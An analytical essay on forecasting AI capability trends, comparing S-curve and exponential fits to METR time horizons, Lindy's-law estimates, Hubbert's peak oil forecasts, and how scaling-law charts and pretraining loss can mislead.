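They used the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They chose the S-curve's ceiling, steepness and midpoint to minimize the average squared difference between the curve and the models' time horizons. This error was 27 for the S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential. The paper gives no unit, but the figures make sense only as squared minutes, so the S-curve typically missed by about 5 minutes and the exponential by about 18.

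Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison isn't fair. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the horizons, so the curve wasn't meant to minimize errors in minutes. Ge and colleagues also measured the errors on the same 15 models they had used for the fit, and the S-curve has an extra parameter, which makes a close fit easier.

They then proposed an explanation for why growth had looked exponential. In their second model, a time horizon is the product of two technologies:

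horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

Here "base" is the ability a model gains from more data and larger size, and "reasoning" is the ability it gains from training to work through problems step by step. Each follows its own S-curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. On this account, base ability levelled off because scaling became too expensive, and reasoning then kept overall ability growing.

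Ge and colleagues fitted this model to the AIs' successes and failures on individual tasks, so they didn't have to treat each horizon as exact. They estimated that the inflection point was 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning, the latter four months after the paper. Their forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off.

The error was 204 with S-curves for the two technologies, 512 with flexible curves called splines, and 2,875 with exponentials. These errors are a poor guide to which shape is right, because the curves were fitted to task results, not chosen to minimize the error in minutes. That is why the version with exponentials did eight times worse than METR's 340, even though it could have matched that figure by setting γ₂ close to zero.

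The paper also includes a theorem about what happens when several technologies multiply. Let σ be the logistic function with a ceiling of 1, and let k technologies have inflection points α apart, with α at least 2:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

Ge and colleagues prove that f grows roughly like e^(kx) until x = 0. Between the inflection points, its logarithm is roughly −(α/2)(k − x/α)², so its proportional growth rate is about k − x/α, which falls steadily to zero as one technology after another levels off. After the last inflection point, f stays between 1/4 and 1.

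The theorem shows how a series of S-curves can look like exponential growth before it levels off. It can't show that AI will level off, because a product of finitely many S-curves has a ceiling by construction. On a logarithmic axis, such a product bends downward throughout, whereas METR's data bend upward. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives METR's doubling times as 196 days for 2019 to 2025 (95% interval 162 to 223) and 131 days since 2023 (107 to 161). The two-technology model can produce such a speed-up, because reasoning arrives late and multiplies existing capability.

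Ge and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They call continued exponential growth plausible and write that their goal is "not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own". They wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile and that such growth depends on further breakthroughs. The version for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Position*, has a firmer subtitle, "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially", but includes the same disclaimer.

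### Why a few recent models decided the result

Fitting a curve to raw minutes gives the latest models nearly all the influence. On METR's older tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 137 minutes. If a curve misses both by 20%, the errors are about 1 minute and 27 minutes, and after squaring, GPT-5's counts about 640 times as much. Estimating GPT-4's horizon at half its actual length would add no more to the total squared error than missing GPT-5's by 2%. Castro and colleagues fitted the logarithm of case numbers for this reason, noting that a linear scale "would give a biased larger weight to later times".

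The S-curve therefore depends mostly on the handful of models from 2025, and it leaves out one of the most important, Claude Opus 4.5. METR added that model to its public page on 19 December 2025, more than seven weeks before the date on the paper. The model's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, over twice that of GPT-5. Ge and colleagues took their data from METR's code repository, which may not have included the result yet.

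The omission matters because the fitted ceiling must have been somewhere between three and four hours. The ceiling is twice the height of the curve's inflection point, and the record models on either side of that point had horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes (o3) and 1 hour 50 minutes (Grok 4), according to tdo.

Opus 4.5 came out five days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the newest model in the data. If the fitted curve was at three hours by then, Opus 4.5 was 109 minutes above it, and adding that model to the data would have raised the average squared error from 27 to about 770 squared minutes. An exponential fitted to the other 15 models might also have been far off for Opus 4.5, which is another reason not to judge curves by squared error in minutes.

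The estimate for Opus 4.5 alone didn't refute the S-curve, because its 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. METR's later estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 (about 12 hours) and Claude Mythos Preview (at least 16) are much stronger evidence against it. METR based these on newer tasks, which raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Even if the fitted ceiling rose by the same 55%, it would be at most about six hours. Opus 4.6 was probably above that, and Mythos Preview, whose interval starts at 8.5 hours, almost certainly was.

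*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a work week. The two-technology model projected that horizons would level off in the second half of 2026, but this hadn't happened by November, when Kinniment and colleagues found them still doubling about every 3.6 months. Four months is a short time to judge that forecast, though.

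The older exponential trend also gave too low a forecast. Cotra calculated that the 2019 to 2025 pace implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours, about half a work week, by the end of 2026. Ge and colleagues were right that forecasts from METR's chart were fragile, but their own S-curve gave an even lower one.

### METR's and Alexander's replies

METR says on its time horizons page that it doesn't fit an S-curve because it sees no evidence that growth is slowing, and because small differences in the data can "yield wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings, when only the left side of the curve is available. The formula supports the second reason. But the same problem affects the S-curve in METR's original study, whose distant inflection point was no better determined than the one Ge and colleagues found, so neither fit can rule an early plateau in or out.

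In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a reply to Ge and colleagues on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander grants that every exponential ends but objects that we can't infer from this when one will end. Forecasters have often expected a trend to flatten just after the latest data. Year after year, the *World Energy Outlook* predicted that the growth of solar power was about to level out, but solar kept growing at the same rate. The United Nations repeatedly forecast that falling birth rates would stabilize, while in many countries they kept falling.

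These examples show that experts can announce a ceiling too early many times in a row, but not how often this happens, because Alexander picked them for a "Hall of Fame" of failed forecasts. Alexander also describes a trend that did stop. The airspeed record has stood at about 3,500 km/h because no government or company had enough reason to pay for anything faster. To measure how reliable such forecasts are, someone would have to collect them before knowing how they turned out. Forecasts of oil production are one long record of this kind.

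### The 22% chance that the trend ends within two years

Alexander thinks the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand what drives it. For people who reject every model of what drives AI progress, Alexander suggests Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something of unknown lifespan will probably last about as long again as it already has. If the present era of AI began in 2019, it is seven years old, and Alexander gives a 22% chance that it will end within the next two years.

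The calculation assumes that we are looking at the trend at a random point in its life. Let a be its age now and T its total lifespan, so that the fraction already over, a/T, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The trend lasts at least s more years if T is at least a + s, which means that a/T is at most a/(a + s). The chance of that is

P(lasts at least s more years) = a / (a + s)

With a = 7 and s = 2, this is 7/9, so the chance of an end within two years is 2/9, or 22%. The chance of lasting another seven years is one half.

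The 22% depends heavily on the starting date. Alexander's own version of the rule counts from the last time the trend changed shape. At the end of 2026, the ECI's pace of 14 points a year is a little over two years old, so by that count the chance that it ends within another two years is almost 50%. The change could also be another acceleration, because the rule doesn't predict its direction.

The formula is also only one of a family called Pareto distributions, in which the chance of surviving is (a/(a + s))^c for some number c. Alexander uses c = 1, which gives a median of seven more years but an infinite average. Alexander also describes the trend as lasting another seven years on average, which would require c = 2. The chance of it ending within two years would then be 1 − (7/9)², or about 40%. Alexander admits not knowing what a Pareto distribution would mean for AI.

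People tend to ask about a plateau after a flat stretch or a disappointing release, when the chance that a trend has ended may be higher than usual.

The most doubtful assumption is that we know nothing about the trend except its age. Under Lindy's law, a trend becomes less likely to end in any given year as it gets older. But if the trend depends on ever more spending, that source of growth becomes more likely to run out as time passes. Spending that grows fourfold a year would be about 16,000 times as large after seven years. The 22% is a useful reply to someone who predicts an imminent end without giving a reason, but it shouldn't outweigh evidence about what drives the trend.

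### When one method takes over from another

An S-curve fit can correctly estimate the limit of one method and still be wrong about the limit of the whole field. Propellers, turbojets and ramjets each improved and then approached a limit, but the airspeed record kept rising as long as a better engine replaced the previous one. A series of S-curves like this can look like one long exponential.

The changeover from one method to the next is a particularly bad time to fit an S-curve. Modis found that one process succeeds another most smoothly when the new one is 3% complete and the old one about 90%. By then, the old method has almost stopped improving and the new one has contributed very little. Someone who fitted a curve then would see strong evidence of a ceiling just before growth resumed.

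By METR's estimates, the best AI time horizon stayed at about four minutes in the year after GPT-4, so an S-curve fitted in March 2024 would have put the ceiling close to that. Two years later, METR's estimate for Mythos Preview was at least 240 times as long. Models without reasoning also improved in the year after March 2024, so four minutes wasn't the limit even for that older approach.

Adding reinforcement learning to an older method would also help explain why Epoch AI found a speed-up in programming and maths but none on WeirdML.

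Stacking can also give a reason to expect slower growth. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending.

Suppose, for example, that a company's total computing power grows fourfold a year, and the share it devotes to reinforcement learning rises from 0.5% to 5% in one year and to 50% in the next. Computing power for reinforcement learning then grows 40-fold in each of those years. In the third year it can grow at most eightfold, because the share can't exceed 100%, and after that only fourfold.

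This is a better argument for a slowdown than a bend in a fitted curve, because it includes a cause and outsiders could test it if companies published how they divide their computing power. It also predicts slower exponential growth rather than a ceiling. Doubling every 3.6 months is still about tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown hadn't started by November 2026, but the forecast covers another year.

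### When a ceiling can be estimated

An S-curve becomes much more useful when K comes from somewhere other than the curve. The early data then have to supply only r and A, which they determine well, and the inflection point follows:

t₀ = ln(K/A) / r

Large errors in K have little effect on this formula's result. If the true ceiling is twice as high as the analyst thinks, the inflection point comes just one doubling time later.

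To make such an estimate, the analyst has to know what causes the ceiling and measure that cause separately. MMLU and METR's task suite have ceilings that come from the tests rather than from AI. The analyst can estimate both without using the trend in scores, MMLU's from its faulty questions and METR's from its shortage of long tasks.

In the simplest model of an epidemic, the final share of people infected, z, depends only on R₀, the number of people each case infects at the start:

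z = 1 − e^(−R₀·z)

If R₀ is 2, about 80% of the population eventually catches the disease, and health officials could calculate this while cases were still rare. The estimate fails if people change their behavior, as Spain's lockdowns show. Castro and colleagues add that even a directly measured value may not be the right one to use in a simplified model.

According to Modis, using an S-curve requires something that multiplies and competes for a limited resource. A new product qualifies because it spreads from buyer to buyer until it runs out of customers. A time horizon doesn't obviously qualify. Analysts can estimate the limits on data, electricity and money for AI, but these are limits on inputs. To derive a ceiling on ability from them, analysts would also need to know how much ability each further unit of input will add, and a new method can change that amount.

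Without a separate estimate of K, a fit can still give a lower limit on it. If an analyst can show that the newest horizons are no more than 20% below the old exponential, y/K is at most 0.2, so the ceiling is at least five times the current level. But an exponential growing tenfold a year would cover that distance in about eight months.

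## Peak oil: what happened to forecasts from fitted curves

Peak oil forecasts are the best-known forecasts that took a ceiling from outside the fitted curve, and they show that such a ceiling can still be wrong. In March 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geologist at the oil company Shell, forecast that US oil production would peak between about 1965 and 1970 and then decline. Hubbert had an advantage over anyone who forecasts AI, because oil forms so slowly that the stock is effectively fixed and production must eventually fall to zero. Peak oil forecasts can also be checked against 70 years of results.

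### How Hubbert drew the curve

Hubbert (1956), in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, relied on two facts. Annual oil production starts and ends at zero, and the area under its curve is the total ever produced, which can't exceed the amount originally in the ground.

Hubbert extended the past data by hand and counted rectangles on the graph. Each rectangle on the US chart stood for 25 billion barrels, so if the country would ultimately yield 150 billion, six had to fit under the curve. Past production already filled a little over two. Output was still rising, and the remaining space also had to hold a long decline, so the peak could hardly fall far from 1965.

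Hubbert based the 150 billion on another geologist's estimate rather than on the curve. The estimate was 110 billion barrels for US land. Hubbert raised it to 130 billion because companies had become better at extracting oil, then added 20 billion for offshore fields. Hubbert also drew a curve for 200 billion in case 150 billion was too low.

In later papers, Hubbert assumed that cumulative production follows the S-curve described in the last section. Annual production is the slope of that curve, so it follows a symmetric bell curve that peaks at the inflection point, when half of the oil is gone. A forecast of peak oil is therefore a forecast of an inflection point, which Ge and colleagues also tried to locate for AI.

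| Region | Assumed total | Forecast peak | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 150 billion barrels | About 1965 | Output rose for five more years |
| United States | 200 billion barrels | About 1970 | Output peaked in 1970 but passed that level in 2018 |
| World | 1,250 billion barrels | About 2000 | No peak by 2009 |

Assuming a third more oil delayed the forecast US peak by only about five years. The last section's formula for the inflection point gives a similar answer. A ceiling one-third higher delays that point by ln(4/3)/ln 2, or 0.42 doubling times. US output had doubled every 8.7 years between 1880 and 1930, so the delay would be 3.6 years. *Methods of estimating ultimately recoverable resources* (Sorrell and Speirs, 2009) reports that in a simple logistic model of world production, each extra billion barrels of recoverable oil delays the peak by only 4.7 days. The forecast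 date can therefore be nearly right even when the assumed total is badly wrong, so a correct date is weak evidence that the total was right.

### What happened to US and world output

US output did peak in 1970, at 9.64 million barrels a day, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. The accurate date came from assuming a total of 200 billion barrels. Hubbert's own estimate of 150 billion put the peak in 1965, but output rose another 24% by 1970. *Hubbert's Curve Piqued Interest*, an article in the petroleum geologists' magazine AAPG Explorer, describes the extra 50 billion as an arbitrary allowance for improving technology. The peak was also about a sixth higher than the 3 billion barrels a year that *M. King Hubbert, "Peak Oil," and U.S. Energy Policy* gives as the forecast.

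Output then declined, apart from a smaller peak in 1985, to 4.95 million barrels a day in 2008, about half the 1970 level. It recovered mainly because companies drilled sideways through dense rock such as shale and cracked it with high-pressure fluid to release the oil. In 2018 the country produced 10.96 million barrels a day, breaking the 1970 record, according to *U.S. crude oil production grew 17% in 2018* (2019), from the government's Energy Information Administration (EIA). EIA's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026) reports another record of 13.7 million barrels a day in 2025 and forecasts 13.8 million for 2026.

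The assumed total was also too low. By the end of 2007, before the shale boom, the US had produced about 197 billion barrels of crude oil, almost all of Hubbert's larger total. It produced another 26.7 billion from 2019 to 2024 alone, according to EIA's *U.S. Crude Oil Supply & Disposition*. Even if output had stayed at its 2008 low until 2017, the total by the end of 2025 would be about 250 billion. Some of this oil came from Alaska, which the forecast is usually taken to exclude, but the Lower 48 states produced 12.8 million barrels a day in 2024, far more than the whole country did in 1970.

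World oil production did not peak when Hubbert forecast it would. By 2009 the world had produced about 1,130 billion barrels of conventional oil, or 90% of Hubbert's total, but Sorrell and Speirs still placed the peak between 2009 and 2031. Later forecasters disagreed on the date, with Mohr and Evans, in *Peak Oil*, citing estimates ranging from 2004 to 2047. Oil & Gas Journal's *Hubbert's model* (2005) concluded that forecasts of world and regional peaks based on Hubbert's method had usually failed.

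### Reading a ceiling off a straight line

Hubbert later developed ways to estimate the total from the data themselves. One of them, now known as Hubbert linearization, became popular because it needs only production figures and a straight line. Let P be annual output, Q cumulative output, K the total and r the early growth rate. If Q follows an S-curve, then

P/Q = r(1 − Q/K)

On a chart of P/Q against Q, the points form a falling straight line that reaches zero when Q equals K. The analyst extends the line to the horizontal axis and reads off the total.

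The table shows an invented region's output, in billions of barrels, at intervals of about four years. The last two columns give the total an analyst would estimate at each date.

| Cumulative output (Q) | Annual output (P) | P/Q | Total, from all points so far | Total, from the last three points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.40 | 6.0% | – | – |
| 50 | 2.50 | 5.0% | – | – |
| 60 | 2.40 | 4.0% | 100 | 100 |
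| 70 | 2.45 | 3.5% | 109 | 116 |
| 80 | 2.56 | 3.2% | 121 | 159 |
| 90 | 2.70 | 3.0% | 134 | 209 |

The first three points lie exactly on a line that ends at 100 billion barrels, and output has just begun to fall, so the forecast looks excellent. Then output rises slightly, perhaps because companies open a new field. Twelve years later, the estimate is a third higher if the analyst uses all the data, and more than twice as high with only the latest points.

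Linearization can also produce a ceiling where none exists. If annual output stayed constant forever, P/Q would still fall as Q grew, and a line through the latest points would always reach zero at about twice the total produced so far. If output started at zero and rose by the same amount every year, the line would reach zero at about three times that total. Only exponential growth gives a level line with no ceiling. The ECI has risen at a steady pace since September 2024, so the same plot would put its ceiling at about twice the current score, whatever that score was.

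Sorrell and Speirs tested linearization on ten oil-producing regions, which they kept anonymous because the data were confidential. For each region, they looked for stretches where the points formed a rough line and checked whether later stretches gave the same total as earlier ones. A region passed if the estimates differed by less than 20% of the oil discovered there by 2007. Only four of the ten regions passed, although five were already past their peak.

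The worst case was Region B, where successive lines gave lifetime totals of 14%, 67% and 559% of what the region had already produced by 2007, when its output had not yet peaked. Fitting separate lines to onshore and offshore fields didn't solve the problem, because both lines broke again. Sorrell and Speirs concluded that linearization is more likely to underestimate the total than to overestimate it, and warned that the lines for the four consistent regions might break later.

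US data stopped following the fitted line after 2008. Peak Oil Barrel's *How Soon Will the World Oil Production Peak?* applies linearization to several countries but uses an EIA projection for the US, because the shale boom made the method difficult to apply there.

Estimates based on exploration had a similar weakness. In 1967 Hubbert used the amount of oil found per foot of exploratory drilling to estimate a US total of about 170 billion barrels. According to Sorrell and Speirs, ten years later Harris refitted those data with standard regression and got 134 billion, less than companies had already discovered by 1966. Harris also applied Hubbert's method to shorter stretches of the data and found that the estimated total tended to rise as the data covered more drilling.

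### Whether production follows a bell curve

Several curves can fit the same production data and give very different totals. Sorrell and Speirs describe a 1962 study in which Moore fitted a Gompertz curve to the same US data that Hubbert had used. The Gompertz curve is an S-curve that slows down more gradually than the logistic. It fitted the data about as well as the logistic but gave a total almost twice as large.

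*Testing Hubbert* (Brandt, 2006) compared curves on a much larger scale, using production data for 139 regions, from US states to continents. Brandt tried bell curves, straight lines and exponentials, each in a symmetric version and in one that could rise and fall at different rates. The comparison penalized extra parameters, and where the scores were close, Brandt also inspected the errors by eye.

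Brandt excluded 16 regions, mostly because they had several widely separated peaks or output too erratic for any of the curves. In 59 of the other 123, the bell curve was the best of the three symmetric shapes. But in the 74 regions with enough data after a peak to test all six curves, the symmetric bell curve was best in only five. The most successful curve, an exponential rise followed by an exponential fall at a different rate, was best in 25.

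In 67 of these 74 regions, output rose faster than it fell. The median rates were 7.8% a year on the way up and 2.6% on the way down. A symmetric curve fitted before the peak would therefore tend to predict too steep a decline and too little total output. Brandt found that the bell curve fitted larger regions hardly any better than small ones, although some forecasters had argued that irregularities cancel out in large regions. Hubbert's most famous forecast was for the US, where production was unusually symmetric and so suited the method well.

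Brandt tested how well the curves described past production, not how well they predicted it. The data ended in 2004, when the US still seemed to be well past its peak. Brandt warned that a few of the declines would probably prove temporary, as the US decline later did.

### The case for Hubbert

Hubbert's US forecast was still much better than its most famous rival. In 1961 the US Geological Survey estimated that the Lower 48 states would yield 580 billion barrels, and concluded that the size of the resource wouldn't limit production capacity for at least 10 to 20 years. Output peaked nine years later, in 1970, and didn't exceed that level for 48 years. Anyone who had dismissed Hubbert's forecast because fitted curves are unreliable would have missed a long decline.

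Defenders also argue that the method was meant for conventional oil, so the shale boom doesn't count against it. The 1956 paper supports this reading. Hubbert's totals covered crude oil that companies could extract with the methods of the time, and the paper listed tar sands and oil shale separately. This "oil shale" has to be heated to yield oil, unlike the rock behind the recent boom. Hubbert also wrote that the US wouldn't necessarily run short of liquid fuel, because it could make more from other fossil fuels.

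This defense saves the forecast by making it less useful. A government that wanted to know how much oil the country would produce in 2025 needed a forecast of all oil, and the curve's forecast of that was badly wrong. The defense also doesn't explain why, in 2007, cumulative output was already 21% above Hubbert's last estimate of the total. Sorrell and Speirs point to deep-water fields in the Gulf of Mexico, which the model could not predict. Some forecasters exclude deep-water oil too, but if they put every new source in a separate category, no amount of new oil can refute the forecast.

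### The assumptions that failed

The amount of oil that people can extract can change, even though the amount in the ground is fixed. In 1956 companies recovered only about a third of the oil underground. Hubbert expected better techniques to make the decline gentler, but not to delay the peak by much. Estimates also changed as exploration continued. For the Middle East, Hubbert replaced an estimate of 155 billion barrels that was less than ten years old with one of 375 billion. By 2009 estimates of the world total had been rising for 50 years and ranged from 2,000 billion to 4,300 billion barrels.

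Hubbert knew that new technology could restart growth in oil output, and his 1956 paper describes a case in Illinois. Around 1905, companies began to find oil there by studying rocks at the surface. Within about five years they had found most of what this method could reveal, and output from those fields declined for the next 25 years. In 1937 companies began to search with seismographs, and in 1940 output reached a second peak, considerably higher than the first. Hubbert expected a third cycle in Illinois. A curve fitted to earlier output could not have predicted the second Illinois cycle or the US shale boom after 2008.

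The bell curve also leaves out prices and policy. The French oil forecaster Jean Laherrère defended it on the grounds that the Lower 48 states have more than 20,000 producers, and the sum of many independent random quantities tends to follow a bell curve. Brandt objects that producers aren't independent, since they respond to the same prices, regulations and political decisions. Oil & Gas Journal's *Petroleum resources pessimism debunked in Hubbert model and Hubbert modelers' assessment* adds taxes, infrastructure and access to land to these influences, and concludes that output rarely follows a bell curve.

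Recent US output shows how much prices matter. The average price of US crude rose from $65 a barrel in 2025 to $84 in the first eight months of 2026. In the two largest parts of the Permian region, in Texas and New Mexico, companies need about $63 to $69 a barrel to cover their costs. The EIA expects higher prices to increase output there by 3% in 2026. But adding prices and policy to the model only partly solves the problem. Sorrell and Speirs note that such models fit past production better but may give much the same total.

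Anyone who estimates a ceiling for AI from limits on its inputs should state which methods the estimate assumes and add a second calculation with a much higher ceiling. Hubbert did both in 1956, and his second calculation gave the accurate date for the peak in US oil production.

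## Reading charts with a logarithmic compute axis

In 1967 Hubbert related oil discoveries to feet of drilling rather than dates. AI developers do something similar with scaling laws, which predict how good a model will be from the computing power, or compute, used to train it.

The measure of quality here is the loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. Developers then test the model on text it hasn't seen. As *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average the results. A token the model gave a probability of 50% counts as 0.69, and one it gave 90% counts as 0.11, so a lower loss means better predictions.

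The scaling law is

loss = E + A·C^(−α)

C is the training compute, counted in arithmetic operations. E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have, because what a writer will write next is never fully predictable. The second term is the reducible loss. A sets its size, and the exponent α sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows. Because this term is a power law, multiplying compute by a fixed factor multiplies the reducible loss by another fixed factor.

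If α is 0.05, ten times as much compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. The next halving takes another factor of about a million.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that loss followed power laws over many orders of magnitude, with an exponent for compute of about 0.05. Its formula had no term E for irreducible loss, so the exponent applied to the whole loss. The paper recommended using most of any extra compute for larger models rather than more text.

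Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as the earlier Gopher, but made it a quarter of the size and gave it more than four times as much text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. A scaling law therefore describes one way of training, and a better method can lower the whole curve without extra compute.

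Hoffmann and colleagues also included E, the irreducible loss, which they estimated at 1.69. In their fit, the reducible loss shrinks with an exponent of about 0.15, so halving it takes about 90 times as much compute, compared with a million times under the 2020 formula. But the reducible loss is only a small part of the total. Their formula gives Chinchilla a loss of about 1.94, of which only 0.25 is reducible. Ten times the compute would lower the total by about 4%, compared with 11% under the 2020 formula. The two exponents can be compared meaningfully only if both fits treat E in the same way.

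### One law on three charts

Suppose that E is 1, α is 0.05 and the reducible loss at one unit of compute is also 1.

| Compute | Reducible loss | Total loss | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | – |
| 10 | 0.89 | 1.89 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 1.79 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 1.71 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.63 | 1.63 | 0.08 |
| 100,000 | 0.56 | 1.56 | 0.07 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.06 |

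On a chart with a linear compute axis, the curve drops almost vertically and then looks flat. If the chart were a meter wide, the first thousandfold increase in compute would take up one millimeter, and 59% of the total improvement would happen there. A reader would see a plateau across nearly the entire chart, even though the same law holds throughout.

The second chart has logarithmic axes for both compute and loss, and the analyst first subtracts E. The points then lie on a straight line with a slope of −α, because

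log(loss − E) = log A − α·log C

On the third chart, both axes are still logarithmic but the analyst leaves E in, so the line bends and becomes shallower. Its slope at any point is −α(1 − E/loss), where the term in parentheses is the share of the loss that is still reducible. In the example, that share falls from a half to a third, so the line's steepness falls from 0.025 to 0.017. An analyst who drew a straight line through the first four points would predict a loss of 1.46 at a million units. The actual loss of 1.50 would look disappointing, even though it matches the law exactly.

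Many published charts are semi-logarithmic, with a logarithmic axis for compute and an ordinary one for the result. The losses in the table bend slightly on such a chart, because each tenfold increase brings 89% of the previous gain. Benchmark scores often look straighter, at least in the middle of their range, where an S-curve is nearly a line. (The vertical scale can bend a trend too, as it does on charts against time.)

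### What a real departure would look like

A bend alone is poor evidence that scaling has stopped working. A better sign is a measured loss above the level that an earlier fit, with E included, predicted for that amount of compute. If the fit predicts a loss of 1.63 at 10,000 units and the model's measured loss is 1.66, the model has only matched what the fit predicts for about 4,100 units. The shortfall is equivalent to losing more than half the compute. Small errors also matter a great deal, because an error of 0.01 in the loss is equivalent to more than a quarter of the compute.

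Some harmless choices also raise the loss above the predicted level. A company may train a small model on more text than the ideal amount because a small model is cheaper to run. It may also change the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If the new tokenizer produces 3% fewer tokens from the same text, the loss per token rises by about 3% even if the model predicts the whole text equally well. A single high result can also come from a failed training run. A gap that keeps widening over several runs, with the same test text and tokenizer, would be much harder to explain in these ways.

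Many people took GPT-4.5's lukewarm reception in early 2025 as a sign that pretraining had stopped producing gains. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow used a relation fitted to other models to estimate how well GPT-4.5 should have done given its pretraining compute. According to TBPN Digest (2025), its benchmark results were close to the predicted curve, a little better in some areas and a little worse in others.

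Part of the disappointment with GPT-4.5 may have come from the size of the increase in compute. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a talk by OpenAI staff, quotes their convention that each whole number in the GPT series stood for a hundredfold increase. GPT-4.5 had about ten times the compute of GPT-4, which is half that distance on a logarithmic axis.

The loss is less conclusive. OpenAI put GPT-4's loss at about 0.91 on its current test text (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) gives 0.876 for GPT-4.5, which is less than 4% lower. If E were zero and α were 0.05, ten times the compute should have cut the loss to 0.81, so scaling would seem to have failed badly. But if E is 0.6, the reducible loss fell from 0.31 to 0.276, or by 11%, as the law predicts. Outsiders don't know E for OpenAI's text, so they can't tell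 from these two figures whether GPT-4.5 fell short.

### How diminishing returns become steady progress

In the table, each extra unit of compute brings less than the one before. Progress over time can still be steady if compute grows exponentially. Let compute grow by a factor of g each year, and let R₀ be the reducible loss at the start. After t years the reducible loss is

R₀·g^(−αt)

With α = 0.05 and compute growing fourfold each year, it falls by 6.7% a year and halves every ten years. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, a benchmark score that gains b points from each tenfold increase in compute would rise by b·log₁₀(g) points a year, or about 0.6b points with fourfold growth.

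The steady rise in the score depends entirely on how fast compute grows. If compute began to double each year instead of quadrupling, the score would rise by only 0.3b a year, half the earlier pace, although each tenfold increase in compute would still add b. If compute grew by the same amount each year, from one unit to two, three and four, the yearly gains would shrink. A model that gained one point per doubling would gain 1 point in the first year, 0.58 in the second and 0.42 in the third.

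### The costs behind a straight line

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, is among those who warn against reading a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis as healthy progress, because each equal step along the axis can require ten times as much compute as the last.

One of OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model, plots accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition, against the compute the model spends on an answer, with compute on a logarithmic axis. A hundredfold increase in compute raises accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, and the points lie close to a straight line. If an answer costs one cent at 20% accuracy, it costs about ten cents at 50% and a dollar at 80%. The second half of the gain therefore costs ten times as much as the first, but both halves have the same width on the chart.

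The other chart plots accuracy against the compute OpenAI used for reinforcement learning. That line is also straight but only about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much compute. When comparing the two methods, the slope matters at least as much as whether the lines are straight, and so does how often the company pays. It pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but it pays for extra compute per answer each time the model is used.

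Ord argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* that AI companies have advertised the gains from reinforcement learning while playing down the end of rapid growth in pretraining. He has also argued that some models cost about as much per hour as a human worker. If progress depends on ever larger budgets, a steady trend could stop when customers will no longer pay.

Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disagrees, at least about compute per answer. As a check, one reader proposed comparing the doubling time of the cost per task with that of METR's time horizon. If the two are equal, the AI's cost for an hour's worth of human work stays the same. If the cost doubles every three months and the horizon every four, the cost grows 16-fold in a year and the horizon eightfold, so an hour's worth of human work becomes twice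 as expensive.

Prices also change, so a chart of cost should use the prices at the time each model was built. If the price of a given level of ability falls tenfold in a year, a developer who waits a year can buy the next equal gain for what the last one cost. Ord's argument is a good reason to print the cost next to the compute axis, but it is not enough to predict when a trend will end.

### Why loss is an incomplete measure

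Loss seems an ideal way to settle arguments about plateaus because it improves smoothly and, unlike a percentage score, has no artificial maximum. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed loss, also called log-perplexity, as a common measure of progress for AI companies and published OpenAI's figures. Two weeks later, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded with Anthropic's figures. Jared Kaplan, who also co-wrote the 2020 paper, is now Anthropic's chief science officer.

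The comparison includes four OpenAI models. The losses and Anthropic's scores come from Anthropic's publication, as reported by 极客慢生活, and the last column comes from Epoch AI's public data.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index | Score on the ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 | 147.1 |

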